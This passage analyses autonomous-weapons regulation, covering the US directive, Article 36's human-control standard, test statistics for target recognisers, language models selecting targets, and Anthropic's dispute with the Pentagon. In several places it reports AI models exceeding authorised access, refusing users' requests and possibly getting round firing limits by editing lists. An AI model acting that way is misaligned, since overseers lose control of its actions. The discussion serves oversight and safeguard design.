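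The consequences of using the same recogniser also depend on the weapon. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports a US military test in which AI alone reached 44% precision and human analysts about 85%. Analysts who used the AI to find where to look exceeded 95%, and the work took about an hour instead of more than five. If precision has its technical meaning here, more than half of the AI's matches were wrong. That was tolerable because an analyst lost only a little time on each false match. If every match had set off a strike, more than half of the strikes would have hit the wrong thing. Users therefore need to understand far less about a recogniser that only makes suggestions, as long as analysts really check them.

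On this reading, using the weapon against the desert column meets the requirement, provided the testers used similar terrain and angles and the munition stops searching before the surroundings can change much. Using it to search for two tanks around a town does not, even if the recogniser classifies 99% of all vehicles correctly. Many real cases fall between these two. For example, a front-line road may carry mostly military traffic and the occasional evacuation bus. The answer then depends on how well anyone knows the traffic and whether the testers tried the recogniser on a bus. People who think good performance is enough would accept the weapon in more of these cases, while Sharkey would reject it wherever it selects the target by itself.

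Whether the recogniser meets the rule therefore depends mostly on the particular use. The exception is a recogniser whose manufacturer keeps the training images and test conditions secret, even from the army that buys the weapon. No commander can then tell whether the desert in front of them resembles the one in the tests, so they cannot have the understanding that the rule requires. Article 36's proposed prohibition would apply to such a weapon everywhere.

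## The United States directive and control through testing

The main alternative to Moyes's position is American policy, which relies on testing weapons and having senior officials approve them. The Department of Defense issued the policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and updated it in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. A drone that follows a marked truck is therefore semi-autonomous, while Harpy is autonomous because its crew selects only a class of radars. The directive does not apply to mines.

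### What the directive requires

Designers of both kinds of weapon must ensure that users can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike. A commander can exercise that judgment when deciding to launch.

Testing has to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses practicable countermeasures. The weapon must also complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator.

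Trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily, including which actions they must take and which the system will take. The officer who ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003 without expecting one to fire lacked this understanding. The directive also calls for technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can explain and audit. These people could be engineers, so an operator might still not know why a recogniser matches one vehicle and not another. But the armed services must also train operators and commanders to understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions.

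Under the directive, a strike caused by a false match is an unintended engagement. Weapons developers must reduce the probability and consequences of such engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's aims. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, but it tasks the department's head of research with overseeing the creation of minimum thresholds.

### Senior review and its exemptions

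Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. The policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The research chief joins them for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. A substantial change to the algorithms, the intended targets or the expected countermeasures requires a new review.

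The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from senior review, though they must still meet its requirements on testing, training and controls. One exemption covers weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack, provided they target objects rather than people and an operator can intervene. Patriot would normally qualify. But if Hawley is right about how poorly people supervise automated systems, the operator's power to intervene may be a weaker safeguard than this exemption implies.

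Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, and their classification depends on how the department intends to use them. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reported in July 2026 that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but are classified as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Commanders may not use them autonomously without approval, but the officials who conduct the senior review may never have examined the autonomous mode.

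The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but this waiver does not cover the testing. Outsiders have little chance of finding out how often the department uses the review or the waiver. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through senior review by 2019, and in January 2023 a defence official declined to comment on individual systems.

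Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the 2023 revision made the review process much clearer without imposing major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic worried that the revision could therefore make such weapons easier to develop. A clear procedure helps developers, but it also gives officials a definite point at which to refuse a weapon.

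### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The 2023 version of the directive may no longer be current. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, it gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update could compress testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgement. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

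A department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator had always been "in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities. The 2023 text does not require this, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can strike without further human input. In April 2026, the Pentagon had approved new targeting doctrine that envisages future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

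Other changes have added pressure to test and review weapons quickly. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that on 28 September Hegseth told officials to complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and to issue interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. Counter-drone weapons that protect bases may already be exempt from senior review, which makes the ordinary reviews more important. On 30 September Hegseth launched a project to create an Autonomous Warfare Command. Its staff will develop a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command is due to begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term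 deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

Faster testing need not be worse testing. But a policy that controls weapons mainly through tests depends on there being enough of them.

### The case for judging weapons by results

Soldiers rarely know how their weapons work internally. A rifleman usually can't explain the chemistry of the propellant, and a pilot usually can't explain the code that guides a missile. They rely on other people having tested the weapons. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an article on the ethics of military AI, points out that combat dogs and human soldiers can be highly reliable even though they are opaque too.

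On this view, civilians are safer if the weapon makes fewer mistakes, whether or not anyone can explain them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human crews hit the wrong vehicle in 3% of strikes and an opaque weapon does so in 0.5%. In 1,000 strikes, the crews would hit the wrong vehicle 30 times and the weapon five times. A commander who rejected the weapon because nobody could explain its mistakes would accept 25 more wrong strikes.

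This is a serious drawback, and Moyes's position has to allow for it. Current weapons may not offer such an improvement. In the published figures for Maven, human analysts identified objects more accurately than the software did, though those figures are old. But a treaty might last for decades, and it would be unwise to base one on the assumption that people will always be better.

Some legal writers argue that human control is the wrong thing to regulate. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, says that fixating on human control distracts from whether a weapon can select and attack targets lawfully. He concludes that the rules on precautions in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I do not require a human to perform the analysis they prescribe, and argues that machines may in future do it as well as people or better. He also cites Masahiro Kurosaki, who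 thinks the law's focus on humans results from its history and could change.

Moyes reads the same rules differently, because they place duties on those who plan or decide on an attack. Jensen makes a fair point that identifying who bears a duty does not settle which tools that person may use to fulfil it. A commander can rely on a radar, for example, without being able to build one. But a commander still needs grounds for relying on an autonomous weapon in a particular attack, and if nobody can explain the weapon's outputs, most of those grounds must come from tests.

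Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 rewrite, told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability. Armies have strong reasons to avoid weapons that hit their own troops or miss the enemy. They have less incentive to keep a weapon from ever mistaking a civilian vehicle for a target, particularly if the mistake wastes only one cheap drone, so the law has to supply the rest of that incentive.

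### What a clean test record supports

Suppose testers present a weapon with n civilian vehicles and it matches none of them. If the chance of a false match is p for each vehicle, and the trials are independent, the chance of this clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the false match rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

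If a weapon makes no false matches in 300 trials, that supports a claim that its false match rate is no higher than about 1%. The same result in 3,000 trials supports a limit of about 0.1%. If the true rate were above the limit, the weapon would have had less than a one in 20 chance of completing the trials without a false match. The true rate could be much lower than the limit, or even zero.

This evidence is useful, and anyone can check it without understanding the software. A demanding standard requires many trials, however. The hypothetical search for two tanks around a town required a false match rate of about one in 12,600, and supporting that rate would take nearly 38,000 trials without a false match. If one false match occurred, the bound would rise to about 4.7/n, and testers would need roughly 60,000 trials.

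Even a rate of 0.1% can allow many wrong strikes if an army uses the weapon on a large scale. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and each of 1,000 munitions passes 100 civilian vehicles before it reaches a real target. About 95 of the munitions, or 9.5%, would match a civilian vehicle first and strike it. Article 36 made the general point in 2019 that applying force repeatedly multiplies the risk from an unpredictable weapon. An acceptable rate therefore depends on how many weapons an army intends to launch and where.

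The calculation also assumes that testers set the number of trials beforehand and report every series. A weapon with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If its manufacturer runs ten such series and reports only the best, it has about a 40% chance of being able to report one with no failures.

Changes to the software cause a similar difficulty. If engineers retrain a recogniser after it mistakes a bus for a tank, the old trials no longer establish its false match rate. The 2023 directive requires further testing after changes, but it also requires proof that engineers can reprogram AI systems rapidly. Both requirements are sensible, but an army that updates its recogniser every week must either repeat thousands of trials every week or accept much weaker evidence about each version.

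### When use does not resemble the trials

The bound applies only if the vehicles in the tests are a random sample of those the weapon will encounter, seen in the same range of weather, terrain and angles.

Independent trials are hard to achieve. A test range might drive the same 30 lorries past a sensor 100 times each, for a total of 3,000 passes. If a false match depends on the design of the lorry, those passes amount to only 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10% (3/30) instead of 0.1% (3/3,000).

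A false match that is rare in tests may be common in use. Suppose a recogniser always mistakes mobile cranes for tanks, and cranes make up one in 2,000 of the civilian vehicles from which the trials are drawn. There is a 22% chance that a series of 3,000 trials contains no crane, in which case the recogniser passes without a fault. The resulting claim that its false match rate is no higher than 0.1% is correct for that mixture of vehicles. But at a port where one civilian vehicle in 20 is a crane, the rate is at least 5%, and the commander could not learn this from the test results.

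*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* makes a similar argument about anti-radiation missiles. According to the article, these missiles generally lock on to the strongest radio source in view and cannot tell a civilian transmitter from a military one. They may "predictably misbehave" where both are present. The missile has then worked as designed, and the fault lies with the user who sent it there. The article concludes that a weapon can be called reliable only for a certain task in the hands of a certain user. A single figure from a test range is therefore not enough, even for someone who judges weapons by results.

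An intelligent opponent makes the problem worse. Random sampling works because no one is choosing which vehicles appear in order to affect the outcome. An enemy who learns that cranes trigger the weapon can park cranes beside a decoy position to use up its munitions. The test results may then have little bearing on how the weapon performs, and even millions more trials of the same kind would not fix this.

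The directive's requirement to test against adaptive adversaries addresses part of the problem. Testers can ask a separate team to fool the weapon, then correct the faults it finds. This is probably a better way to find dangerous triggers than driving thousands of ordinary cars past the sensor. But the team's tricks are not a random sample of the enemy's future tricks, so 3/n does not bound how often the enemy's will succeed. If the team failed 300 times, that would be encouraging, but it would not show that the enemy's tricks will work less than 1% of the time.

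The armed services must also monitor weapons after fielding and identify changes in the environment that call for new tests. Monitoring can catch faults that the trials missed, but a fault may kill people before anyone detects it. If a munition destroys itself, someone has to inspect what it hit to find the fault.

### How far the two views agree

In Article 36's 2019 paper, Moyes asks commanders to know which objects will trigger a weapon and relies on testing to find this out. Moyes does not ask them to know the sensor values behind a strike, or ask pilots to read missile code. Defending an opaque weapon by pointing out that pilots cannot read such code therefore does not answer Moyes's argument.

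Besides a good test score, the directive requires operators and commanders to understand the weapon's limitations. An important limitation of a tank recogniser, for example, is that it also matches cranes. Both sides also want limits on time and area. The directive classes some homing munitions as semi-autonomous if the user's procedures make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view. This is close to Moyes's recommendation that users know what the weapon will match and keep everything but the intended targets out of its reach.

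In practice, both would benefit if testers reported false match rates separately for buses, lorries, cranes, tractors and other objects, in each set of conditions, instead of giving one overall rate. This would be expensive. Supporting a rate of 0.1% for each of 20 kinds of object would take 60,000 trials without a false match, and repeating them in five kinds of terrain would take 300,000. Simulation could provide many of these trials, but only to the extent that simulated objects produce the same sensor readings as real ones. Testers could save money by focusing on the objects likely to be present where an army plans to use the weapon, but commanders would then need to use it only in those places.

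The limits on area also differ somewhat. The directive requires the weapon to stay within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, which may be to search a province for a week. Article 36 calls for limits tight enough that the commander's legal judgement is still valid when the weapon strikes. A weapon could therefore comply with the directive's limits but clearly fail to meet Article 36's standard.

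### What still divides them

Suppose a recogniser has passed 3,000 well-designed trials, but its developers cannot say what other objects it might match. Those who judge weapons by results would accept the remaining risk if it is lower than the risk from a human crew. Article 36 would object that users cannot keep an object away from the weapon if they don't know that the object can trigger it.

Neither answer is satisfactory everywhere. In a small, well-observed area, such as the desert around the enemy column, unknown matches matter less and a low measured rate adds real protection. In a town, the commander would be relying on the measured rate where it is least likely to hold. Article 36's argument is stronger there, unless the results come from trials in very similar towns and an enemy has had little opportunity to interfere. If such trials did show that people made far more mistakes,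 insisting on understanding would lead to more civilian deaths, and Article 36 would need to explain why the requirement was still justified.

Part of its explanation would concern responsibility. The 2019 paper calls it "wholly unsatisfactory" for commanders to excuse the destruction of civilian vehicles by saying they did not know the weapon would match them. That is persuasive if someone could have discovered this beforehand. But if the false match was unknown, the commander may have followed the training, the testers met their standard and the officials approved the weapon properly. The directive lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure and requires people to use weapons with appropriate care, but it does not settle who should be held responsible when everyone took that care.

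Defenders of the American approach can reply that war already includes accidents for which nobody deserves punishment, such as a well-made shell that falls short. The comparison is reasonable for rare faults, but less convincing if an army knowingly fields thousands of weapons that it estimates will hit civilian objects at a certain rate. Even if the army could not foresee which objects would be hit, the officials who accepted that rate ought to answer for the decision.

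The two sides also disagree about how to make these requirements binding. The directive is department policy, so a president can order a rewrite in 90 days. Article 36 argues that national weapon reviews alone cannot create shared international standards, and it wants a treaty, which the United States has resisted. Congress could make parts of the policy harder to change. The Senate's version of the 2026 defence bill, as NOTUS described it in June, would write some of the testing rules into law and require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. It would also forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not specify what that judgement would involve.

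## Weapons whose triggers are settled after launch

The American directive and Article 36's proposals both rely on people examining a weapon before launch. This helps the user only if the weapon's target profile is the same when it strikes as when people examined it. The profile could differ if the weapon keeps learning during operation, or if a language model works out from a written order what counts as a target.

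### Learning during operation

In 2023 Moyes told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that he was not sure any existing weapon was plainly impossible to use with meaningful human control. But he said that a weapon that kept learning its target profile after it entered operation would "straightforwardly be incompatible" with effective control by the operator.

His reason is that a commander decides before launch whether the expected civilian harm is acceptable, based on what the weapon would match at that moment. If the weapon then revises its profile, the commander has judged a profile that the weapon no longer uses. In the earlier example of 20 tanks and 80 other vehicles, 96% of the recogniser's matches were tanks. If learning in flight raised its false match rate from 1% to 10%, only 70% of matches would be tanks. The commander, who approved the attack based on the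 96% figure, would still have to answer for the less accurate attack that followed.

A weapon that keeps learning in flight could improve, but it has little reliable information to learn from. Nobody labels the images it collects, so the program may have to treat its own confident matches as correct. If it gives a tractor a score of 0.91 and the threshold for a target is 0.9, it will adjust its parameters to score similar tractors higher, making it more likely to mistake them for targets too. An operator could supply better labels by confirming or rejecting each match, but could then also decide whether to strike.

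The best argument for learning in operation is that a fixed profile goes out of date. A recogniser trained only in summer will not improve by itself when snow falls. But a commander who knows it was tested only in summer can decide not to launch it in snow, whereas with a weapon that adapts, the commander cannot tell before launch whether it will adapt well.

Engineers might let the weapon narrow its profile but never widen it, so that the weapon could strike only things the commander had already accepted as possible matches. This would be safer than unrestricted learning, but the commander's forecast could still fail. Suppose the approved profile matches 19 tanks and one excavator, and the munition is equally likely to reach any of them first, so the risk of hitting the excavator is one in 20. If learning narrows the profile to exclude all the tanks, the excavator is the only match left,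 and the munition will keep searching until it finds the excavator.

A rule against target profiles that change needs careful wording. Article 36 suggested in 2019 that states could prohibit profiles that can change during operational use. Read literally, such a ban might cover the simple trackers on Ukrainian drones, which update their stored picture of a marked truck in flight. The pilot knows which object the picture should show, so the updates don't undermine the pilot's judgement unless the tracker switches to another object. A weapon that learned to correct for wind would not raise Moyes's concern either, because its target profile would stay the same.

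A learning program follows a fixed rule, since its designers specified how each new observation alters the parameters. But a commander would have to know everything the weapon would encounter in flight to predict the target profile from that rule.

Learning after launch also makes it harder to know what a whole stock of weapons will do. Walker asked the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee to imagine launching autonomous weapons, with one going behind a hill and another to the commander's right flank. They learn from different surroundings, and "the following day they will be very different machines". Testing one would no longer show what the other will strike.

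Walker added that one weapon might receive a software patch that the other missed because it was behind the hill. This can happen to any weapon that accepts updates by radio, whether or not it learns. A fairly simple remedy is for each weapon to check its software version and not strike unless it matches the one the commander expects. This check does not solve the problem for weapons that learn, because nobody has tested the version that each weapon has produced for itself.

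### Retraining between missions

Engineers can retrain a weapon between missions without creating this problem. Article 36's 2019 paper accepts such changes if someone has approved the new profile for use in that weapon and the commander understands it. The commander then judges the profile the weapon will use.

It is less clear when an update needs a new legal review. According to the same paper, states at the Geneva talks have generally argued that a review is necessary if a change significantly affects how the weapon operates. With a hand-written profile, an engineer can often see whether a change is significant, as it plainly is when a mine's threshold drops from 150 kg to 10 kg. But retraining can alter millions of parameters at once, and an engineer can tell little from the size of those changes about which objects now match the profile.

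Two versions of a recogniser can have the same accuracy score but misclassify different objects. Suppose the old and new versions each misclassify 100 of the same 10,000 test vehicles. The errors may be on the same 100 vehicles, or they may not overlap at all, in which case the versions disagree about 200. Testers need to run both versions on the same images and examine every object on which they differ. If the new version no longer mistakes buses for targets but now mistakes tractors for them, its score may be unchanged, but a commander who has been keeping buses out of the area needs to know about the tractors.

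A sensible rule would base the level of review on what has changed for the user. Adding lorries to a profile of tanks should require a full review, because many lorries are civilian and targeting them raises a new legal question. A correction to the navigation software usually would not need one. If engineers retrain a recogniser solely to stop it matching buses, they should test it again and inform commanders. But lawyers may have little new to decide if the intended targets and settings are the same and the tests reveal no new false matches. Requiring a full review every time could also do harm, because the army might go on using the version that matches buses while it waited.

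A government could also try to use one review to avoid later ones. It might approve a weapon that can rewrite its own profile, then claim that the rewritten profiles need no review because the reviewers already accepted that the weapon could change. Moyes anticipated this argument in Article 36's paper and thought it would be highly damaging to the purpose of reviews. The reviewers would never have examined the profiles the weapon went on to use. Existing law also has no explicit rule on weapons that develop their own profiles.

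### Giving an order to a language model

A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, and it responds to text with text. Multimodal models also accept images. A commander could type "stop the lorries supplying the bridgehead", and a multimodal model on a drone could use the order and the drone's video to select a vehicle to strike.

Such a model need not learn during operation. Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, does not change by itself once it is running on the US defence department's systems, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic cannot update it like ordinary software and must train a new model to replace it. The department and outside cloud companies test each new model before the department approves it for operational use.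 Replacing and testing models this way resembles the retraining between uses that Moyes would allow.

A weapon's target profile can vary between missions even if its model's parameters are fixed. A tank recogniser with fixed parameters applies the same profile on every mission. A language model's choice of target also depends on the wording of the order, the images and everything else in its input, so the profile for a mission does not exist until the commander types the order. An order to attack vehicles "supplying" enemy forces, for example, might or might not cover a civilian van bringing bread or a lorry driving away empty. The commander may not have thought about either case, and the model's interpretation could be reasonable and still differ from what the commander meant.

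This also makes testing harder. If testers need 3,000 trials to check a recogniser, and commanders might word an order in 50 ways that differ enough to matter, checking each wording equally well would take 150,000 trials, and a commander could still type an order in a way that had not been tested.

One advantage of a language model over the tank recogniser is that a commander can ask it before launch what it will treat as a target. The commander can then correct a misreading, and investigators will have a record if something goes wrong. But the answer is only another output of the model, so testers would have to check whether the model picks the same vehicles from video as it lists in its answer.

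The choice of target may also vary between drones. Many language models select their words partly at random, so they can interpret the same order differently. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten drones independently has a 95% chance of interpreting an order as the commander meant it. The chance that all ten do so is about 60%. Engineers can remove this randomness, but the drones will still receive different images and messages. Over several hours, these accumulate in a model's input and can alter its later choices without changing any parameter. Walker's two weapons could therefore come to behave differently even if their software were identical and frozen.

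In Article 36's 2019 paper, Moyes discusses a German proposal to limit the Geneva talks to systems that assess changing situations without pre-defined goals. He thinks this might be an unsatisfactory starting point, but that a ban on systems that define their own target profiles could be useful. A drone given a typed order has a pre-defined goal, so the German wording might not cover it, even though nobody has defined its target profile.

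### Anthropic's dispute with the defence department

In early 2026 Anthropic and the US defence department argued over whether the company could forbid the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The department had used a version of Claude for national security since March 2025, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. On 9 January 2026 the department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, issued an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy required "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

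Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". He wrote that the leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He supported partially autonomous weapons like those in use in Ukraine, and thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical for national defence. He said the department had not accepted his offer to work with it on reliability.

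On 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of its models. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that the department must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and ordered the department to designate it a supply-chain risk. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

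Amodei objected mainly on grounds of reliability, although he also called for oversight and for guardrails that he said did not yet exist. A more reliable model might satisfy him, but Moyes would still ask whether its users understood what would trigger force. Hegseth insists on lawful use, but that would not resolve Moyes's concern, because existing law does not expressly require users to understand the trigger.

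The department also worried that Claude's behaviour might change after delivery, much as Moyes worries about weapons that keep learning. In a 2 March memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" and that Anthropic might alter it during military operations. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic could access or alter a model once it was in use, and ruled that the main measures against the company were unlawful.

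On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a supply chain risk designation that the Pentagon had given Anthropic under a different law. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through training, so the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

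Even a model that doesn't change after delivery can refuse orders its users expected it to carry out, and its replacement may refuse different ones. Refusals reduce the military gain that commanders can expect, so commanders need to know when a weapon will not fire as well as when it will.

The knowledge a weapon's users need is divided between the developer, Anthropic, and the department. In a January email quoted in the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". But Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts and does not supervise its tests. The department knows how it uses the models, but it did not train them. The litigation between them makes it harder to give users information from both.

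### Doing too little or too much

Amodei gave no error rates in his statement. The order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treats it as undisputed that language models can produce responses that diverge from their trainers' goals. The risk is higher when a model acts with little or no supervision.

In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the general commercial version instead of the one for government. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. These examples didn't involve weapons and don't give a failure rate. But they show that a model can refuse its users' requests or exceed what they authorised, and anyone testing one for a weapon would have to measure how often each happens.

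Small error rates add up over a mission. Suppose a model stays within its authorised scope in 999 of every 1,000 decisions, the errors are independent, and a flight involves 200 decisions. The chance of at least one decision outside that scope is then 18%. Many such errors might be harmless, such as briefly crossing a boundary without striking anything, so testers would need to count those that lead to a strike separately.

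The defence department already tests models with prompts that resemble real uses and compares the results with human responses. Testers could adapt this method by giving a model and several officers the same order and video, then comparing the vehicles they select. If the officers disagree with one another, the order is probably too vague for a model to follow reliably, and the commander should rewrite it.

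### Choosing only from approved profiles

Engineers could restrict the model to a list of profiles approved beforehand, so that it could not create new ones. Lawyers and testers might approve five, including one for tanks and one for a type of air-defence radar. The model would pick the profile that best fits the order, and a separate program would apply it.

This gives the commander something definite to judge, because only those five profiles can trigger force. But if the model chooses among them after launch, the commander must be willing to accept any of the five in that area. Suppose the drone will pass 200 civilian vehicles. A profile that falsely matches 0.1% of them would produce 0.2 false matches on average, while a crude lorry profile that falsely matches 2% would produce four. A commander who expects the model to choose the first profile has still authorised an attack that may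 use the second. The commander could remove the lorry profile for that mission, but the model contributes less as the list gets shorter, and nothing once only one profile is left.

The model could instead choose the target profile before launch. The commander would type an order, the screen would show "air-defence radar, northern sector, 40 minutes", and the commander would confirm or correct it. The profile would then stay fixed. If the commander understands the profile, this satisfies Moyes's requirement. Automation bias is still a danger, but a busy officer can check a short label more easily than a paragraph from the model. However, the weapon could no longer adapt to a new situation after jamming had cut its link, and that ability is one of the main reasons an army might want a language model on board.

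A government may treat the five profiles as parts of one large profile, and let the model switch between them in flight, only if the commander knows what will cause a switch and has judged the attack under every profile the weapon might use. People can understand and test a rule such as "if the radar goes silent, search for its launcher", but not an instruction such as "choose whichever profile best serves the mission".

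The list restricts only the kinds of object that the weapon can strike. The model might correctly choose the tank profile and then search the wrong valley, so the limits on area and time must also be outside its control. With general access to the drone's computer, the model might get around these limits by editing the list or sending a firing command by another route. The incidents Anthropic reported in July are a good reason to guard against this. Engineers could put the list, the boundaries and the firing circuit on separate hardware that accepts nothing from the model except a number from one to five. Reviewers could check that barrier without understanding how the model makes its choice.

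## AI that holds fire

Engineers could restrict AI further by allowing it only to stop strikes. A weapon might hold fire, for example, when its software recognises an ambulance, a red cross or someone surrendering. This seems to avoid most of Moyes's worries, because the AI never triggers force.

Lord Sarfraz raised a similar idea when he asked Moyes about a "smart landmine". Moyes answered that the negotiators of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty had rejected such technical fixes. He also told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that it was "extremely fraught" to have AI separate civilians from combatants, since whether someone is a lawful target depends on context.

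The negotiators' decision doesn't prove the argument was wrong, and sensors have improved since 1997. Galliott and Scholz (2018) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* that the United States never ratified the treaty and instead adopted a technical remedy, mines that can destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. They consider such mines much less problematic in marked, confined areas such as the Korean Demilitarised Zone. A timer limits how long a mine is dangerous but not what sets it off, so an active mine will still explode under a farmer, which an AI veto is meant to prevent.

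### Minimally just AI

Jai Galliott, a former Australian naval officer who studies military ethics, and Jason Scholz, a defence scientist, make the fullest case for a veto. They ask why a missile with an advanced seeker could not recognise a red cross and abandon the strike. In their design, people choose the target as usual and give it to the weapon. The weapon then strikes unless it detects a protected object or behaviour near the target that the planners had not expected, in which case it switches to a failsafe. Its detection list would include protected symbols and signs of surrender, and engineers could also store the locations of hospitals, schools and religious sites.

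One of their examples is a guided bomb that hits a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses it. The planners may have had good reason to choose the bridge and no way to know a train would be on it. A sensor in the bomb might detect the train in the last few seconds.

Galliott and Scholz call this "minimally just" AI. They contrast it with the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", a program that checks each proposed use of lethal force against the laws of war, including proportionality, and the rules of engagement. They think a program that must reason about everything the law permits is prone to error, whereas theirs only has to recognise a short list of things it must not hit.

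Their design hardly conflicts with Moyes's requirement. If a person has chosen a specific target, the weapon is not autonomous under the definition used here, and its user knows that the order to strike triggers force. The harder case is a veto on a weapon that finds its own targets.

### Testing the idea

An Australian targeting aid called Athena AI grew out of this proposal. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes software that looks for non-combatants, injuries, protected symbols and signs of surrender. It alerts an operator but does not block the weapon. Lawyers and ethicists helped the developers write a 70-page framework, which the team reviews every six months. Scholz and Stephen Bornstein of Athena AI co-wrote the paper, which does not report how often the software detects or misses a protected person. Without those figures, it is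 impossible to estimate how many lives the software might save.

An alert helps only if the operator acts on it. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 81 Australian officer cadets and mock labels that imitated Athena's. Each cadet played a gunner protecting colleagues from 500 metres away, watched 12 short clips and decided whether to shoot a person who walked into view. The person took out a rifle or gun in some clips and a camera or phone in others. Some clips had a correct label, some an incorrect one and some none. The labels made no statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions, either in clear clips (54 cadets) or in darker, blurred ones (27 cadets).

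The cadets could have used help deciding when to hold fire. When someone in military clothing raised an oddly shaped camera and the label was incorrect, a cadet had about a 32% chance of correctly holding fire in the clear clips and 20% in the blurred ones, according to the researchers' statistical model. The paper also gives 96% and 86% as the rates of correct decisions when holding fire was right, but those figures fit the rest of its data only if they are the share of decisions to hold fire that were correct. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after seeing the first mistake.

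The study did not test a veto. Its clips contained no protected emblems, none of its labels was an instruction to hold fire, and 27 cadets are too few to rule out a moderate effect. But the results give some reason to prefer Galliott and Scholz's automatic veto to an alert, which a gunner can ignore.

### When a missed detection does no harm

In Article 36's 2019 paper, Moyes expresses the veto as a formula in which the target profile is x, unless y is nearby. For example, x might be the heat of a tank's engine and y a red cross. In an attack on a single target, the veto can only prevent a strike. If the software recognises an ambulance beside the tank, the weapon holds fire and the ambulance crew survive. If it misses the ambulance, the weapon does what it would have done without the AI.

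By this logic, even a veto that works half the time is better than none, and nobody has to understand why it fails the other half. An unexplained error by the tank recogniser, however, could kill someone who would otherwise have been safe. The argument is strong, but it holds only if nothing else changes when an army adds the veto.

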